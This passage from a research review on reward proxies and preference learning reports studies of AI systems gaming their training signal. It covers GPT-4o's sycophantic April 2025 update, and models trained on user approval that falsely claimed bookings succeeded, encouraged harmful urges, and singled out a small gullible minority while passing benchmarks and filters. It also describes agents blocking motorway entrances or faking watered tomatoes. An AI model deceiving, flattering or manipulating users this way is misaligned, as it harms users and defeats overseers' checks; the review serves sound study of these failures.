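Fixes can also overcorrect. Zha and colleagues tried the loop on a public test of whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law. The first round of fixes helped with ordinary hearsay. But on 14 statements offered for a reason other than to prove them true, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 93% to 50%, and the weaker Kimi K2.5's fell from 79% to 29%. A second round raised these scores to 100% and 86%. The researchers had used some errors on the test cases to design the first fixes, so the final scores do not show how well the rules would work on new cases.

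### Deployed rules compared with always approving

For daily use, the researchers turned the audit rules into a Python program and kept editing it during 22 days of deployment. About three quarters of appeals succeed, so a program that approved everything would also agree with the auditors most of the time. The table compares the two programs, and its ranges are 95% intervals.

| Cases | Learned rules | Always approve | Rejections that the learned rules caught |
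|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 79.6% (77.0 to 82.0) | 74.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 from just before the deployment | 77.3% (75.3 to 79.3) | 76.6% | 29% |
| 894 from a recent week | 76.8% (74.2 to 79.5) | 74.6% | 34% |

The only clear lead in accuracy is on the cases the researchers used for development. On the other two sets, the interval includes the score for always approving. The set from the recent week also isn't a fully independent test, because some late edits responded to patterns in it.

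The program approves an appeal when the evidence is inconclusive, and this default decides most cases. This is reasonable if most appeals deserve to succeed, but it means that much of the program's accuracy comes from the approval rate rather than from anything it has learned about liability. The program does correctly reject about a third of the appeals that were rejected, whereas always approving would miss them all. It also did better than the company's earlier system, a language model that scored 72.7% on the first set, which is worse than always approving.

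On 139 cases not used in the repair loop, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 82.7% of the time without rules, 74.1% with the first rules and 77.2% with the repaired ones. Zha and colleagues think that capable models follow written rules even when their own judgment is better. But the repaired rules did help the model catch 90% of the rejections instead of 56%, and choose the right category for 48% of cases instead of 37%.

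The auditors' decisions are also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before they decided. If an auditor accepts a wrong recommendation, the system's error is logged as correct. Zha and colleagues call this their most important methodological caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to measure accuracy, and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation. The researchers all work for the carrier, and the records are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the figures.

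### Features that predict people's choices in chat data

Engineers can read a written audit rule, but they can't directly read what a reward model has learned from people's choices between chat answers. Researchers therefore have to work out which features of the answers the model may have learned from.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no list of suspected proxies in advance. It converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers and takes the difference between them. A small neural network then learns to describe each difference using a few features from a set of 32. A language model looks at pairs that score high on a feature and names the feature, for example "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with the length of the two answers held constant.

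They applied the method to seven collections of human preferences. The table shows some of the effects, in percentage points. LMArena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment and PRISM, participants talked with models about their values.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
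| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

"Don't mention sustainability" is probably a proxy for the intended rule, which was apparently to stay on the subject. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so dislike of environmentalism is unlikely to be the main reason for their choices. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The two rules agreed because sustainability was irrelevant to so many of the prompts in the collection. A reward model that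 learned the proxy would also mark down a good answer to someone who wanted to reduce their household's emissions.

A model could similarly learn from people's choices in HH-RLHF never to express doubt, even though those people may only have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible.

A preference for lists and headings is more likely to be real, at least for most people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 points. But the researchers estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs, so a rule to always use bullet points would be wrong for them.

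The votes against refusals fit the definition of a proxy less easily. In many of these pairs, one model correctly refused a harmful request while the other complied, and users chose the one that complied. These users may have got exactly what they wanted, but the developer wants a model that refuses such requests. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing.

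People's preferences also vary with context. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and the resulting model may learn a rule about jokes that matches neither group's preferences.

Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations. People may choose answers with headings because those answers are also better organised. In a check against annotators' written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature that the method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those it had not found. This is good evidence that many of the features matter to people, although a reward model can also learn a feature that doesn't matter to them.

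### Changing one feature at a time

To measure the effect of one feature, researchers have to change it and leave the rest of the answer alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each new version to undo the change, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

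The reward models disagreed with people in over half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. For list formatting, they preferred the list in nearly nine out of ten pairs and disagreed with people in only about 15%, so people evidently liked the lists too. Jargon therefore looks like a proxy for expertise and vagueness like a proxy for broad coverage, while list formatting looks like a real preference, consistent with the results from Community Alignment.

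Length is harder to classify because a complete answer often needs more words, and people who choose the longer answer may be choosing it for its completeness. In these pairs the extra length was mostly padding, but the reward models still scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, so they had learned to reward length to some extent even when it added no information.

The reward models had all trained on the same collection of human choices, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in a sample of 2,500 pairs. When only one of two answers was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon is slight, and may have arisen because people who know a subject use its vocabulary. But a reward model that has learned even a slight preference scores the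 answer with jargon higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal. A system that always picks the higher score will then pick the jargon every time in such cases, although annotators chose it only slightly more than half the time.

On average across the five features, people's choices in the rewritten pairs slightly disfavoured the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model's choices favoured it (+0.36).

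People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models were close to that. But language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced people with such a judge would therefore favour flattery more than these people did.

However, the researchers generated the opinions in the flattery test, such as the view that modern art is lazy, so the human judges were assessing replies that flattered someone else. People may be less critical of a reply that praises their own opinion, which is the situation users are in when they press the thumbs-up button.

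### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the new version was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second OpenAI account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

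OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the intended rule was to help users without simply pleasing them. One proxy was whether users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings often match how helpful a response was, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but not when a user would rather hear agreement than an accurate answer.

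During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

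Neither account includes an estimate of how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI does not report training a version of the update without that signal, so its explanation is plausible but untested, at least in public. OpenAI also says users' stored memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

The checks before release failed, and the mistake is easy to repeat. The new version did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model that has learned to please users will score well on these measures, so the trial had the same weakness as the training signal.

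Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good.

### How the true score rises and then falls

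A person who uses a slightly wrong rule to choose between two drafts will usually still get an acceptable draft, because both came from a writer who wasn't aiming at the rule. Training a model to satisfy the rule is different because it pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, even if the result isn't acceptable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

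Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect in language models. Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then trained a language model to maximise a small model's score and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

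The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R(d) is the gold score, measured relative to the language model's score before this training. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the trained model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how quickly further training reduces the gain. Both constants depend on the small reward model and its data. The logarithm is natural.

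With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the curve runs like this:

| Distance d | Gold score R(d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks where log d equals α ÷ β − 1. It falls to zero where log d equals α ÷ β, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. Beyond that point, the model is worse than it was before training. A developer who watches only the small model's score gets no warning, because that score is still going up.

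Under ordinary assumptions, random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. An answer whose learned score is ten points above average will then have a true score five points above average, on average. Optimising the learned score therefore still raises the true score, but by less than the learned score rises. For the true score to fall, either the noise must behave differently or the reward model must make a systematic mistake, such as overrating jargon, which training can push to extremes.

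Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly improved on guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not overoptimise noticeably more. A penalty for moving too far from the original model worked like stopping training early. It halted the decline in the gold score but did not improve the score at any given distance from the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this last result may depend heavily on their training settings.

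They also say that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where the curve would be infinitely steep. Their "gold" model was itself a learned approximation of human judgment, so the experiment shows how one reward model's scores change when a system optimises for another's.

Later work found the same shape in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. A correction for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The correction removes one proxy, but a model can still exploit others. Smaller models also increased length further beyond what the training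 data contained, which suggests that a limited model relies more on simple features.

### Training on users' approval

OpenAI's accounts leave open what thumbs-up data would do without other signals to restrain it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked replies that supported it.
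- In *booking-assistance*, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see that it had.
- In *action-advice*, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they did it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In *political-questions*, users revealed their opinions through the way they asked about politics.

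The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, it held thousands of simulated conversations, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations got a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to reply more as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less as it had in the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

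Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-talk, the model learned to encourage users' urges and even to advise users on how to act on them. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with extreme views. In action-advice, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and more users made that choice.

The booking setting shows the difference between the intended rule and the proxy most clearly. Users wanted a booking, but they gave good ratings when they believed they had one. Lang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user cannot see that an installation has failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Both replies avoided the poor rating that users tended to give an honest report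 of the error.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people in a real therapy conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran therapy-talk with two kinds of users. Some were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, and the model received background information suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The rest were independent and rewarded sound advice.

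Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most approval overall. According to the blog post, the number of gameable users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris although little of its training text is about Paris. If so, a service with many millions of users could have enough gameable users for a model to learn this behaviour, even if they were much rarer than 2%.

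Harm of this kind is easy to miss in an audit because conversations with users who aren't gameable are fine. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from those users.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. The model that had targeted the gameable 2% of users scored about the same on them as before training. The benchmark questions contained none of the cues the model used to identify those users.

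### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they barely reduced harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have believed the safeguard had worked.

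The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one given written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably, and the filters failed in two ways.

In the booking conversations, the filter caught false claims of success but usually missed attempts to talk the user out of the trip. The model stopped making those claims and discouraged users from travelling instead. This may be worse in practice, because a traveller will eventually find out that a booking doesn't exist, but someone talked out of a trip has no reason to complain.

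In therapy-talk, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to produce them anyway. Among the borderline conversations that passed the filter, slightly more supportive replies still got better ratings. The model apparently learned from this that more support is better, and began giving replies more supportive than any left in its training data. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. It could still have blocked those replies before they reached a user, so it might be more useful during deployment than during training.

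The model almost never changed course when given a chance to reason before replying. In the reasoning the researchers read, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even though they had not trained its reasoning. Written reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. But someone who checked the reasoning for stated bad intentions would usually have found none.

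Similar behaviour emerged in a second model family, Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. But all the models tested were fairly small and dated from 2024, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede that action-advice is unrealistic, and say that tests with real users would be costly and could be unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback in lower-stakes tasks can lead models to mislead the people who judge their answers. The simulations show that a model trained on approval can learn harmful behaviour when some users reward it and little else in the training counts against it. Approval was one of several signals in OpenAI's update, so the simulations can't show how much it contributed there.

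Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. An assistant that remembers its users has information about each of them. Williams and colleagues suggest that such an assistant could learn harmful behaviour from one user's feedback and show it only to that user.

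## Ways to tell the intended rule from a proxy

A random audit would eventually expose the edge rule, but it could take hundreds of deliveries if the edge rule and the laptop rule rarely produce different results. It is usually quicker to ask the person a well-chosen question, find out their reason, or set up a scene in which the two rules must produce different results.

### Asking about a discriminating case

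The household robot could ask, "If the laptop were in the middle of the table, could I put the glass here, near the edge?" One answer would help it more than fifty further objections to glasses beside the laptop. *Information gain* puts a number on this difference. It starts from the *entropy* of the robot's probabilities, which measures how uncertain the robot is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the candidate rules, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely rules have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain rule has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

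At the 5% error rate used earlier, either answer to the robot's question leaves it 95% sure of one rule. The answer reduces its uncertainty (entropy) from 1 bit to 0.29, a gain of 0.71 bits of information. Asking whether a glass may stand beside the laptop while the laptop is near the edge gains nothing, because both rules forbid it. A second question about a case where the rules differ would gain only 0.17 bits on average, because the robot would already be fairly sure.

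*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used information gain to teach a robot how someone organises a fridge. The robot watches two demonstrations, and a language model writes five preferences that fit both. The model also writes two questions for each pair of preferences, 20 in all, and predicts how a user with each preference would answer. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain, updates the probability of each preference by Bayes' rule and checks whether it needs to ask another question.

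The system stops asking questions once it has a plan for the groceries that would do nearly as well as the best available plan under every preference that is still plausible, so it may never find out which preference is right. Likewise, a robot delivering a glass could skip the question if at least one spot on the table satisfies both the laptop rule and the edge rule.

In 100 test cases with a language model playing the user, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time. A method that summarised the demonstrations without asking questions was right 35% of the time, and two methods that left the questioning to a language model were right 39% and 43% of the time. APRICOT asked 2.15 questions on average, 72% fewer than the method with 39% accuracy and 46% fewer than the one with 43%.

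Wang and colleagues counted a preference as right if it led to a plan that satisfied the user in the test scenario. Two preferences can produce the same plan for today's groceries and different plans next week, so the 58% may overstate how often the robot found a rule that would keep working. The method also assumes that one of the five candidates is equivalent to the user's real preference; if none is, the questions can only help the robot choose among wrong answers.

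Choosing questions more carefully does not always improve results. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks when it is unsure whether a placement is acceptable. They also tried choosing questions by how broadly the answers would apply, but this did not improve the robot's performance. They did not compare it with APRICOT.

### Questions that people can answer in their own words

A language model can also ask questions without starting from a list of candidate rules. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 made up examples for participants to judge, or asked yes/no or open-ended questions.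 It then predicted each participant's answers to new cases.

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. Interviews led to better predictions than participants' own written instructions in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written instructions on all three topics, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

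On the email task, written instructions led to slightly worse predictions than no information. The difference may have been chance, but some participants did misdescribe their own preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A concrete example can reveal an exception that the person didn't think of when stating the rule.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played invented people. The simulations matched human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question. This is a reason for caution about APRICOT's results, which come from a simulated user, although fridge preferences may be easier to simulate than moral ones.

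Spending five minutes answering questions is reasonable when setting up an email filter, but a household robot might need to learn dozens of rules. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that avoids some questions by responding to an ambiguous request with several interpretations and an answer for each. In training, the model gets more reward on ambiguous requests when its answers cover more of the acceptable ones. The user doesn't have to answer a question but has more to read. This works for text, where the user can ignore the answers they don't need, but a robot putting away a glass has to choose one place for it.

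### Letting the person edit the inferred rule

People don't always volunteer the reason for a correction, so a system can show them what it has inferred and let them change it.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with moral dilemmas and films. Their system starts with a language model that turns each option into a list of 4,096 numbers. Someone's choice between two films could depend on any of these numbers, and 20 choices are far too few to determine which. The system therefore narrows down the possibilities:

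1. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs.
2. It condenses the reasons into ten dimensions with names, such as "emotional depth" or "humor intensity" for films.
3. It judges which options score higher on each dimension.
4. A statistical model finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches each dimension.

The system can then learn a person's preferences along ten named dimensions. Each time the person chooses between two options, it shows the three dimensions on which the options differ most and what it would infer from the choice, such as that the person loves emotional depth. Some participants could only keep or remove each inference, while others could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system uses these answers as a starting estimate of the person's preferences and adjusts that estimate to fit their choices.

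The researchers preregistered two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted choices it had not yet learned from. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| What the system added | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
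| Keeping or removing inferences | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing inferences on a scale | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions made the largest difference, but random directions are a weak baseline. In a fairer comparison, the named dimensions did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation among the options. A model can therefore be readable without losing accuracy.

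Participants' edits improved accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, or less than one extra correct prediction in 20 choices. Accuracy fell slightly for films, but that could be chance. Edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, so systems that use them should ask for them early.

### When people approve a rule that does not match their choices

People may also approve of an inferred rule that doesn't describe what they choose. In the films experiment, participants who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used their edits, and they rated the predictions based on it higher. But their edits had not made the system better at predicting their choices.

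Part of the reason may be that participants recognised their own edits in the summary. Also, participants judged summaries made with the original settings, while Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the accuracy gains with settings tuned afterwards. The tuned settings usually gave the edits less weight, which suggests that the original settings gave them too much.

Neither choices nor edits are reliable enough to overrule the other every time. Someone may sincerely want to watch more serious films but pick a comedy after a long day. For the email address, though, the participant's verdict on a concrete case was probably a better guide than the rule they had written.

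A system can ask people to check a rule together with one of its consequences. When the robot asks whether it should keep drinks away from the table's edge, it could add that it would then put this glass beside the laptop in the middle. The email filter could point out that its rule would reject every university address ending in ".edu". People can picture these consequences when they approve or reject the rule, and their answer also shows the system what they want in a case where the possible rules give different results.

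### Keeping several rules that fit

Most training methods produce a single model, even when the data fit several rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to train a network to learn different rules and choose between them later. In the paper's example, every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would get every training photo right. A photo of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, because the background classifier would label it a camel.

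DivDis needs labelled training photos and unlabelled photos in which animal and background don't always go together. The network has two or more outputs, called heads, that share most of its layers. Training makes every head accurate on the labelled photos and makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photos as close to statistically independent as possible.

Independent heads work better here than heads that always disagree. If one head recognises backgrounds, a head that always gives the opposite answer on the unlabelled photos may also be relying on backgrounds. With two equally common classes, independent heads agree about half the time, as expected if one recognises animals and the other backgrounds. The system then picks the unlabelled photos on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

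Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos of birds, where every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each system handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two networks trained independently scored 34.8%, and using a person's labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had evidently learned much the same proxy, so neither was a good choice.

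The same problem can affect methods that ask people about cases where several reward models disagree. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores the disagreement about a pair of behaviours as

disagreement = 4 × n₊ × n₋ ÷ N²

where N is the number of reward models, and n₊ and n₋ are how many favour each behaviour. If ten models split five to five, the score is 1. If they split nine to one, it is 0.36, and if they all agree it is 0. The system asks the person only when the score passes a threshold. But if all ten models have learned the edge rule, their score for a glass beside the laptop in the middle of the table is 0, and nobody gets asked.

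How well DivDis works also depends on how often the proxy gives the right answer on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied this rate and found that DivDis worked best when the proxy was right half the time. D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones, worked best when the proxy was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these conditions. If the proxy is right in every unlabelled case, neither method can tell it from the intended rule.

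A developer who doesn't know the proxy can't easily check how often it is right, and so can't tell which method suits the data. Switching from the best to the second-best network design or pretraining method also lowered performance by up to 20 points. Using more than two models did not help much. If none of the models has learned the intended rule, a person's labels can't make the procedure work.

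For the household robot, the unlabelled data could be photos of tables with the laptop in many different places. Nobody would have to judge most of them. But if the household never moves its laptop, the photos would have to come from somewhere else.

### Paired cases

Engineers who suspect a particular proxy can test for it directly. They take a case, change only the suspected feature, and see whether the system's answer changes. For the glass, this gives four scenes:

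| Glass near the edge? | Laptop beside the glass? | Laptop rule | Edge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| Yes | No | Allows | Forbids |
| No | Yes | Forbids | Allows |
| No | No | Allows | Allows |

The engineer creates the second scene by removing only the laptop from the first. This changes the answer of a robot that follows the laptop rule, but not of one that follows the edge rule. In the third scene, the engineer instead moves the glass and the laptop together to the middle, and only the robot that follows the edge rule changes its answer. This test uses only the robot's answers, so it also works for rules stored in a network's weights.

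Barzdukas and colleagues gave a language model the same questions under two different labels. Because only the label changed, the gap in accuracy showed that the model's answers depended on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models using rewritten answers, and TellOnce does something similar for its written checks using small test cases.

One pair is not much evidence, because a system may use a proxy only some of the time. If 30 pairs produce no unwanted changes, the true rate of such changes could still be almost 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no unwanted changes. A program can often generate pairs of text quickly, but rearranging 300 tables takes much longer.

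The engineer must also make sure that only one feature changes. Taking the laptop away also removes clutter, so a robot that had learned to keep glasses away from clutter would pass the test in the table. Replacing the laptop with a closed book of the same size would expose this rule, because the robot would keep glasses away from the book too. Changing only one feature is harder with text, because a longer answer may also be more complete, and shortening it may remove something useful.

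A paired test shows which features the system's answer depends on, but a person has to decide whether those are the right ones. For example, in a home with a toddler, the robot that ignores the laptop and avoids the edge would be right. The test also covers only the features that somebody thought to change. Methods such as the one from Movva and colleagues can suggest others to test by finding features that predict people's choices.

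### Repairing a reward where people disagree with it

Engineers sometimes already have a reward function that works for most cases, and replacing it would waste what it gets right. In *Trace2Policy*, the researchers repaired written audit rules wherever they disagreed with the auditors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do something similar for numerical rewards. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the original reward and learns a number to add to it:

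repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction to the reward is a neural network whose output starts at zero. PBRR trains a system on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates human drivers. A person says which behaviour is better, and PBRR updates the correction and repeats the process. Because the system has just been trained to maximise the reward, its behaviour tends to reveal where the reward is too generous, including in unusual cases that an ordinary log may lack.

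In one test, self-driving cars earned reward for high average speed. They learned to block a motorway's entrance to keep other vehicles from joining and slowing the traffic. Suppose the proxy reward gives blocking the entrance 10 points and ordinary driving 6, but the person prefers ordinary driving. PBRR could raise the score for ordinary driving or lower the score for blocking. If it lowers the score for blocking by 7 points, ordinary driving leads by 3, and the usual formula predicts that the person will prefer it 95% of the time.

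PBRR favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour because it minimises this sum:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

The preference loss measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the person's choices. L⁺ penalises any correction to pairs that the proxy reward already ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the behaviour the person preferred. Without these penalties, PBRR could learn to overrate the reference policy, which may be mediocre and better only than a policy that blocks a motorway. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so enough evidence can override the assumption that the original reward is mostly too generous.

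Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small game about watering tomatoes. They averaged the results over three runs and scaled them so that the reference policy scored 0 and a system trained on the true reward scored 1. PBRR ended above 0 in all four tests and matched or beat every competing method, including ones that learned a reward from scratch. After two updates, it was ahead of every competing method in all tests except traffic, where it tied with one.

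When the researchers trained the insulin system on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, its performance eventually got worse. The repaired rewards for traffic and the pandemic still worked after longer training. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a reward can be good enough for a certain amount of optimisation and fail beyond it.

All the preferences came from a program with access to the true reward. This matters especially in the tomato game, where going to a certain square makes dry tomatoes look watered. The program had access to the tomatoes' true state, but a person watching through a camera might be fooled into preferring this behaviour, and PBRR would then leave the fault in place or make it worse. A person would also have to compare complete runs, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin test.

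### Deferring when no rule fits

If none of a system's rules explains the corrections, asking more questions about those rules won't help. The system can detect the poor fit and act cautiously or hand the decision to a person. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm acted cautiously by making smaller changes after pushes that its known features explained poorly.

When corrections are yes/no verdicts, a system can count how many contradict its best rule. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, the correct rule has about a 1% chance of conflicting with three or more of ten. So if the best rule conflicts with three of ten, that is evidence that the correct rule isn't on the system's list of candidate rules. This check is less reliable with a longer list, because one of 1,800 wrong rules may fit ten verdicts by luck.

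This check can't detect a proxy that fits every correction so far. If the edge rule explains every objection in the log, a robot with no category for laptops has no sign that anything is missing. Deferral helps once the person objects to a glass in the middle of the table, which the edge rule can't explain. It may limit how often the robot repeats its mistake, but it won't prevent the first one.

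A system can also defer because it can't tell what it is looking at. *HumblePRM* (2026) trained a vision-language model to decline to answer when an image is too ambiguous. On 931 questions about ambiguous images, the original model declined for the right reason 48.7% of the time. Rewarding only its final answers made almost no difference (48.3%), but rewarding each step of its reasoning raised the figure to 61.6%. On questions about clear images, the two kinds of reward helped about equally.

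The paper's explanation is that a reward for the final answer is the same whether a model overlooks the ambiguity or notices it and answers anyway. Even the better model failed to decline properly in almost four in ten cases. A missing rule is harder to notice than an unclear picture. If a robot has never needed to distinguish laptops from trays, a sharp photo of a glass beside a laptop won't look ambiguous to it.

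How cautious a system should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a good placement earns 1 point and a bad one loses 10, for example, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 91%. Zhang and colleagues ran one study with unequal penalties, but it failed its own validity check, and they make no claims about safety. A robot that defers too often also leaves people doing the work it was supposed to take over, and learns little unless they tell it what they decided.

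### What each method needs

These methods place different demands on the people who use and build a system.

| Method | A person's time | A list of candidates | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a discriminating case | A few short answers | Needed for information gain, but not for open interviews | A description is enough |
| Editing the inferred rule | A quick check after each choice | The system must have a name for the right feature | Not needed |
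| Keeping several rules | A few labels | Not needed | Many unlabelled ones |
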